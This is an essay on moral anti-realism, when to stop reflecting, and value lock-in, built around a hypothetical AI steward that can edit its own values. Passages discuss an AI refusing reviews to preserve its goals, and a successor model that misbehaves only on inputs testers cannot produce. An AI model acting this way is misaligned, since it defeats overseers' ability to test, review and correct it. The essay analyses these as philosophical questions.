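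Arbitrariness is more troubling when a choice overturns much of what the agent used to believe. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* examines "radical moral theorizing", which gives up many ordinary judgments to get a simple, unified theory. A realist can defend this by arguing that a simple theory may be more likely to be true. Suppose each of ten kinds of act could be either wrong or permissible. A theory with ten separate possible duties allows 1,024 combinations. A theory on which one feature makes acts wrong, with 20 candidates for that feature, allows only 20. If both theories allow the combination we seem to observe, and each treats its own combinations as equally likely, the observation is about 51 times as probable on the simple theory. This could outweigh a few conflicting judgments if those judgments are fairly likely to be mistaken.

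Anti-realists can't use this defense, and Zhao finds their alternatives weak. Simple theories aren't necessarily convenient to use, since working out which act would produce the most happiness can take far longer than making an ordinary judgment. Anti-realists also can't demand a deeper explanation for every moral distinction, because explanations have to stop somewhere. They might just prefer simple theories, but morality also concerns what other people have reason to do. Zhao uses a principle of Enoch's to argue that people should not insist on a mere preference when a decision affects others who don't share it. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, someone who wants to see a film should not insist on the film.

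Zhao uses "realism" more broadly than usual, for any view on which there are moral truths in a demanding sense, even if they depend on people's minds. An idealizing subjectivist who thinks reflection has one definite answer might therefore count as a realist and could treat simplicity as evidence about that answer. If values are decided rather than discovered, there is no such answer for simplicity to be evidence about. A steward that dropped its attachment to tradition to make its values neater would then be acting on a taste, and closing the schools for that reason would be wrong. This conclusion requires Enoch's principle, which the steward might not accept.

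### Could both groups of copies be right?

Kirwin (2023) argues in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* that differences like those among the steward's copies are compatible with values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes, though such disagreement may seem to favor the decision picture. A janitor, a botanist and a detective who walk into the same study will notice different things, all of which are really there. People may differ in the same way in which valuable things they can appreciate. Someone moved by classical music and someone moved by the blues may each be responding to something good, so neither needs to be mistaken.

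Changes in what people value often feel like coming to see something. Rothko's paintings used to bore Kirwin, and when she came to like them, it seemed to her that their depth had been there all along. She thinks people can also lose the ability to see value. She used to enjoy foreign art-house films, and she believes her current preference for crime shows reflects a loss of patience and stamina. She doesn't present these experiences as proof of realism, since other views might also account for them.

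If Kirwin's model fits the steward, the copies that gave up tradition may have gained a clearer view of welfare but lost sight of something else. A steward that deleted its fondness for old festivals could then make a real mistake that it might be unable to notice afterwards. This would be a reason to keep some copies that can still appreciate the festivals, even after the steward had otherwise made up its mind.

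But this kind of realism would not remove the need to decide. Kirwin thinks that some comparisons between values have no definite answer, and that fully appreciating one value might rule out appreciating another. The steward could discover that welfare and tradition are both good and still have to commit to one of them.

### When to stop reflecting

Gloor describes a spectrum of strategies for reflection. At the conservative end, an agent already has convictions, meaning opinions it protects from change. At the open-minded end, it tries to learn as much as possible without favoring any view. The steward could be conservative about caring for the inhabitants' welfare and open-minded about whether tradition matters. Gloor thinks neither extreme suits most people.

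Open-minded reflection may never end by itself. More information and time don't necessarily make wondering what to value feel any different, so an agent could keep facing difficult judgments with no sign that it had reached the right answer. Its reflection must become more conservative at some point to produce a result. If there were a moral truth that everyone could recognize after enough study, the agent could wait until it saw that truth. Without one, Gloor thinks there is no ideal time to do this. Even an agent that keeps deferring is shaping itself into one that trusts the procedure more than its own moral intuitions.

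Longer reflection can also change what an agent cares about. In many imagined reflection procedures, the outside world stands still, and there is no hunger or abuse for the agent to address. Gloor suspects that people in such surroundings would be more likely to devote themselves to protecting a future utopia than to ending present injustices. A copy of the steward that reflected for a thousand years without meeting a child who needed a teacher might likewise come to care about different things.

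The bet on convergence gives an agent reason to stay open-minded only if it has no firm convictions to lose. Gloor compares complete moral views to mountains. Someone in fog should explore, but someone who has already chosen a mountain could lose it by starting the search again.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the steward's reflections would converge on an answer it would otherwise miss, and that finding this answer would be worth 10. If the steward has no convictions, reflection is worth 2, ignoring the time and effort it takes. Now suppose the steward is firmly committed to tradition, and that if its reflections didn't converge, there would be a 50% chance that they would lead it to abandon that commitment for no good reason, which it would count as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, so reflection is worth 2 − 4 = −2. The committed steward should reflect only if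 the chance of convergence is above one third.

This calculation assumes that losing a conviction is as bad as missing the answer. Gloor defends the comparison by arguing that a conviction and the answer matter for the same reason, which is that certain features of a view strike the agent as worth building its life around. If all careful thinkers found the same features compelling, he would say that moral realism was true, but their agreement would not change how the features appeal to each of them. The argument works against realism if realism means that careful thinkers would converge. A realist who thought that cruelty would be wrong even if every careful thinker approved of it would not accept that an appealing conviction is worth as much as the truth.

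Strong conviction is also poor evidence that reflection has nothing to offer. Gloor acknowledges that many intelligent and apparently decent people in the past did not notice the moral catastrophes around them. Carlsmith, replying to him, agrees that confidence gives people some reason to reflect conservatively, but adds that even very uncertain people might prefer to reflect that way. The steward could reflect in a way that filled in the gaps in its values and was unlikely to disturb its deepest commitments, but this would protect those commitments whether or not they were worth protecting.

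### An agent that could settle its values today

If the steward's values can be discovered, the waiting model applies. With *m* = 1 and *s* = 3, reflecting before deciding about the schools gains 0.76. If the steward has to decide its values and already knows the relevant facts, it has no hidden value of *u* left to learn and the gain is 0. A steward that isn't sure which is true should multiply 0.76 by the probability that its values are discoverable to get the expected gain. If the delay loses 0.05, the steward should wait when that probability is above about 7%.

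So an agent that leans strongly toward the decision picture can still have a reason to wait, but this reason weakens as the agent becomes more capable. If the steward ran thousands of copies of itself and they remained divided however long they reflected, the probability that its reflection had a single answer might fall to 2%. Waiting would then gain only about 0.015, and the steward should act. It might still suspect that there are moral facts independent of its attitudes, but that would be a reason to wait only if it could learn about them.

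The steward's present commitments could give it another reason to wait. Suppose it has resolved to live in every settlement before making up its mind. On Chang's account, this commitment can create a reason to wait if the steward's given reasons don't settle whether it should. But the reason seems to last only as long as the commitment does. Chang tests whether someone is still committed to giving Harry a kidney by asking whether Harry's need still strikes them as a reason. If the steward became impatient, its reason to wait might disappear just when it was needed. White endorses a principle that people can't create or cancel reasons at will, and if he is right, the resolution never gave the steward a reason.

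The steward could make its resolution harder to drop. If it told the inhabitants that it would wait ten years and they planned their lives around this, going back on its word would betray them. Chang counts this as a given reason, and it would remain even if the steward changed its mind. The steward could also give the elders sole power to close the schools until the ten years were up, much as White thinks someone giving up smoking should throw away her leftover cigarettes even though she might later have to buy more. These measures can hold back a steward already committed to waiting, but they don't give an uncommitted one a reason to adopt them.

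The steward may also have reason to wait so that it decides well. Even if no answer is correct in advance, it could decide in ignorance, in a passing mood, or without having noticed one of its options. These risks justify a short delay, but they are a weak reason to wait for years, because a capable steward could check its facts, imagine life in each settlement and reconsider in several moods within an afternoon. To prefer a slower process, it would need a standard by which slower was better, and on the decision picture that standard would have to come from something it already cared about.

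The inhabitants' interests could give the steward reason to hold back for much longer, since it can't satisfy them by thinking faster. Gloor separates the question of what to live for from how to treat people who live for something else. A voter can be convinced that her party is right and still accept losing an election. Likewise, the steward wouldn't need to remain undecided to show restraint. It could decide today that it values only welfare as an aim of its own and still refuse to impose that aim on people who want to keep their dialects.

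If the steward already cares about the inhabitants' consent, or if moral facts require it to, it also has a reason not to edit itself to stop respecting their choices, even if nothing else about its idealized values counts against that edit. If it doesn't care and there are no such facts, telling it that its choice is arbitrary would not give it a reason to wait.

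## When does settling one's values become lock-in?

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls outcomes for a very long time and is hard to revise. An agent's decision about its values leads to lock-in only if the agent can also preserve those values and has enough power to make the world follow them. If the steward decided today to value only welfare, people in the settlements might never notice. The council could dismiss the steward next month, or the steward's views could shift over the next century.

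### Settled values without lock-in

A philosopher who reaches firm convictions at sixty and dies at eighty without followers has settled her values without locking them in. A steward that kept a perfect copy of its mind but governed one valley for a fixed term would also have preserved its values, but it would control very little. Another steward might have unbreakable control of every settlement and still be undecided about tradition. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, grants in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a dictator could later reflect or give up power. But he thinks dictators are less likely to reflect at length, because they never have to answer opposing arguments.

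Definitions of lock-in combine these conditions in different ways. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition, described in *What is lock in*, requires a single highest decision-maker whose values don't change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) allows for several powerful actors. It defines global value lock-in as a change after which powerful actors, who could previously have ended up with many different values, hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. The paper acknowledges that this covers both a ruler who rashly fixes a best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it probably won't change its mind. The difference matters for the steward because a good new argument could still change the thoughtful society's values, so they are not really hard to revise.

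How long a steward's values stay in control depends on whether it keeps those values and whether it keeps power. Suppose each year there is a chance *d* that its values change and a chance *p* that it loses power. If both chances are small and constant, its present values will control the settlements for about 1/(*d* + *p*) years on average. With *d* at one in a billion and *p* at 1%, that is about 100 years, and copying its mind more accurately would make almost no difference. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the two annual chances would have to add up to about 0.7 in a million. Immortality alone may therefore add little to a ruler's time in power. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

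But the chances needn't stay constant. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods (10,230 years) and would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the chance started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. A ruler could therefore start moving toward lock-in before having the technology to complete it.

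### How a digital agent could preserve its values

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to preserve complex values for millions of years. This would be easier for Clippy than for the steward. Clippy could copy its utility function and compare each copy with the original. The steward has no separate list of its values, so it would have to store its whole mind.

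Storing a mind exactly mostly requires redundancy. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of damage before the next check, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The steward can protect its computations the same way, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common result. For a computation of *w* steps, the total work grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*. These methods fail if one event, such as a meteor strike, damages every copy at once, so the steward should keep copies in many places.

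Error correction keeps a stored mind the same, but a mind that governs has to learn, and learning can change its values even when every computation is correct. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting the saved original. For a difficult decision, the steward's institutions could start several fresh copies of it, brief them on the facts in different orders and let them compare conclusions. They could also reset the agents that did the daily work and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. A majority vote among many copies would remove random drift, but it would not help if one persuasive argument changed all their values in the same way.

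The steward would also have to check its successors. Testers could give a successor thousands of simulated chances to betray the original values, and examine its internal computations for signs that it was trying to work out whether the situation was real. But it might plan to misbehave only when it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Supervisors would then have to watch it whenever it received such an input. The saved original would at least provide the same standard for judging every generation, which would help with the small errors in choosing successors that Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak modeled.

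An institution that feared drift could also stop its agents from thinking about certain things. If copies of the steward reached different verdicts depending on the order in which they heard some arguments, the institution could keep those arguments from all of them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values could remain stable if an institution prevented philosophical progress. So even if an agent's values lasted a million years, that would not be evidence that they were its idealized values.

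They are less certain about preventing drift than about storing information or protecting an institution that already dominates the world. Still, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They argue only that this would be feasible, not that people will do it. Their argument also assumes that people find out how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

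### The long reflection

MacAskill opposes early lock-in because he thinks people can't yet see their own mistakes. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he observes that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would be like, and that their descendants found their errors obvious. He made a similar point in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, arguing against locking in today's best guesses.

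He and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted the idea of a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best future would be before taking steps it can't reverse. In a comment on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord says it should ideally last thousands of years and that he meant it to come before superintelligence. People would keep arguing through philosophy, politics and religion, without a formal structure. They would delay radical technologies and choices, such as spreading through the galaxy, until they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable. Ord calculates that humanity could delay for at most millions of years before it started to lose an appreciable fraction of the future.

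In the waiting model, humanity's *s* is very large and its *c* is tiny. But this *c* leaves out the people who live during the wait, who might go without cures or wealth that faster progress would have brought.

MacAskill's 2025 essays add reasons to think early lock-in is a real danger. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. One possible cause is self-modification. A zealot could make their faith unshakeable, and other people might face social pressure to make their hatred of some view permanent. This would matter in the long term if those people also stayed in power for a very long time.

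By 2026 he was treating the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a broader term for any intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future. His provisional list of what viatopia needs includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Keeping the future open may therefore require some of the same stability as lock-in.

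Dai objects that a long reflection makes lack of time seem like the main problem. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and don't realize it, care a great deal about status, and are easy to mislead with flattery or plausible arguments. Ord agrees about most of this but regards fixing such flaws as part of the reflection, and he is encouraged by three thousand years of moral progress, often in very difficult circumstances. He would deal with the immediate dangers first and then reflect. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has mostly corrected these flaws, since overconfident people might, for example, end the reflection early. His worry seems especially serious for any plan to settle humanity's values at the end of the reflection, because the people who decided it was complete would be relying on the judgment it was supposed to improve.

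*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* describes a different worry. Hanson, an economist, thinks the regime that held back change might continue forever, and that living under it would alter people's values. If he is right, an attempt to avoid lock-in could cause it.

### Two histories of the same closure

Suppose the steward runs an unmodified copy of itself through the reflection that defines its idealized values. The copy concludes that only welfare matters, and the steward fixes its own values accordingly. It then closes the schools and makes sure that nobody can reopen them. In a second case, the steward thinks there is a 60% chance that the reflection would give this answer, but doesn't wait to find out. It edits itself to value only welfare and closes the schools just as permanently.

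The steward knowingly gambles with its own idealized values only in the second history. Using the ratings from the hedging example, closing the schools at once is worth −2 on average, while reflecting first and then choosing is worth 7.2. The early choice therefore loses 9.2 in expectation, minus any value that would have been lost by reflecting. The steward still has a 60% chance of having guessed correctly, in which case both histories turn out the same. If it guessed wrong, it will never regret the choice, because it has edited away the concern for tradition that would have caused the regret.

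The inhabitants may lose just as much in either history, because even a correct answer is only about the steward's own values. A weaver in one of the valleys might still value her dialect after ideal reflection, and in that case the closure would be bad by her idealized values.

Lock-in can also change what later inhabitants would conclude. If the steward raises every child to prefer the common language, it changes where each child's reflection starts. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse their leader, because someone would have designed them to. Their approval would not show that the regime suited the people who lived there before.

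Both histories also prevent later correction, and the loss is greater in the second. Even a steward that had computed its answer could be wrong, because it might have left an important book out of the library or because subjectivism might be false. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that closing the schools is a mistake worth 23 points. If it paid one valley to keep teaching its dialect, it would have an even chance of finding the mistake in time to undo it. That option would be worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 23, or about 0.6 points. The steward that chose early put the chance of a mistake at 40% before it edited itself, so by that estimate the same option was worth 4.6 points.

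### Acting on settled values without locking them in

The valley that keeps its dialect is an example of a reversible commitment, in which the steward acts on its values almost everywhere but preserves what it would need to change course.

Another method is to schedule a review. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorize them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution naturally expired after 19 years. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and these took effect four years after that. MacAskill says that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

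He also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. The better measure depends on whom the review is for. A steward that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would do 20,000 years' worth of thinking in 20 calendar years, and 20 years' worth in about a week. But the inhabitants would need the 20 calendar years to find out what life without the dialects was like, and they would have learned almost nothing after a week.

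The choice of reviewers matters at least as much. If copies of the steward that value only welfare conducted every review, they would always renew the closure. Inhabitants whose upbringing the steward had designed might do the same. A review can correct the steward only if some reviewers could disagree with it and have the power to reopen the schools.

This is one reason to divide power. For advanced AI, MacAskill recommends buying military systems from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee them, and building superintelligence through a group of countries or within one country that distributes power widely. But divided power can become permanent too. If defense were much easier than attack, each group could hold its territory forever and impose its own values there. Ten stewards, each with one valley, could lock in ten sets of values, and someone who disagreed with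 her valley's steward would benefit from the division only if she could move.

An agent could also preserve a method of working out its values instead of the values. MacAskill thinks a somewhat mistaken method might correct itself, whereas an agent with somewhat mistaken values would probably try to keep them. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* replies that even a slow process involving many people is just another reflection process, and that pursuing its result to the extreme could still be terrible. The commenter recommends not optimizing too hard for any set of values and starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty.

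### Why would an agent that was certain agree to this?

An agent that is certain of its values and cares only about promoting them has no reason to risk a review. If reviews took place every 20 years and each had a 2% chance of replacing the steward's values, those values would have only a 36% chance of lasting 1,000 years without interruption. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in one's values can seem "morally reckless", because fascists might later take over. A fascist could make the same argument about liberals. The argument for preserving one's goals therefore gives any such agent a reason to refuse reviews, however it arrived at its values.

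The steward would accept a review if its settled values included enough respect for the inhabitants' choices. Otherwise, it might accept one because other people could stop it from getting its way. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that the United States should want to share the benefits of superintelligence, since 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. An agent that valued every slice equally would be indifferent between the two, so the argument holds only if each extra slice is worth less than the one before. If value grew with the square root of the share, for example, 80% of the pie would be worth 0.89 and the gamble would be worth 0.8. But if the agent grew strong enough to have a 95% chance of taking everything, the gamble would be worth 0.95, and the agent would no longer want to share.

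Trade has a similar weakness. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how partial agreement about ethics, together with trade or compromise, could lead to a mostly great future. A steward that valued only welfare would lose 2 points by having the schools teach both languages instead of closing them, so inhabitants who loved their dialects could offer it something worth 3 points in return. But if the steward could take what they offered, it wouldn't need to bargain.

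It would make more sense to strike the bargain while both sides could still refuse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent their compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. The steward could then make a promise it couldn't break after becoming stronger. Such a treaty might last forever, so unless it included a review, it would lock in the parties' compromise instead of one side's values.

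An uncertain steward also has a reason of its own to set up reviews that it can't later cancel. It may expect to become certain one day but not know whether that certainty will come from sound reflection or from a mistake. Suppose it gives sound reflection an 80% chance and a mistake a 20% chance, and the reviews would lose it 1 point if its reflection was sound but save it 10 if it was mistaken. The reviews are then worth 1.2 points on average. Once it was certain, it would expect the reviews only to lose it 1 point, even if its certainty came from a mistake.

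### When lock-in might be worth having

Some lock-in may be desirable. Finnveden and colleagues say people might want to make basic human rights and bans on weapons of mass destruction permanent. They also argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should expect to enter one eventually. If that chance were 0.1%, the society would have about a 99% chance of entering one within 5,000 years. A long reflection that did nothing to prevent this would probably end in whichever form of lock-in came first.

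Lock-in can also be justified when the alternative is worse. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%. If surviving without that government is worth 100, accepting the government yields 95 and refusing it yields 99 on average, so people should refuse. If the risk of extinction were 10%, refusing would yield only 90 on average, so they should accept.

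This assumes a mild form of lock-in. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* suspects that most kinds of lock-in with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. At that level, the government would be worth accepting only if the risk of extinction were above 90%.

The case for lock-in as protection against value drift is harder to assess. Economic competition might gradually push the settlements towards values that none of their inhabitants would endorse. Fixing people's values now would prevent that, but it would also prevent any changes that come from hearing good arguments. The commenter who warned against optimizing too hard also suggests anchoring the future to the values people held in 2026, then admits that if past civilizations had done the same, they would have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands.

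Finnveden and colleagues describe a compromise in which an institution would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. In the settlements, a permanent rule could forbid any steward from closing all the schools at once or abolishing the reviews. This would lock in much less than a permanent closure would, though MacAskill warns that a commitment to minimal moral norms could lead to more thorough lock-in over time. Someone would also have to interpret the rule. If an AI enforced it, the AI would have to decide whether the inhabitants had changed their minds through reflection or manipulation, and its answer would depend on what its designers had taught it to count as reflection.
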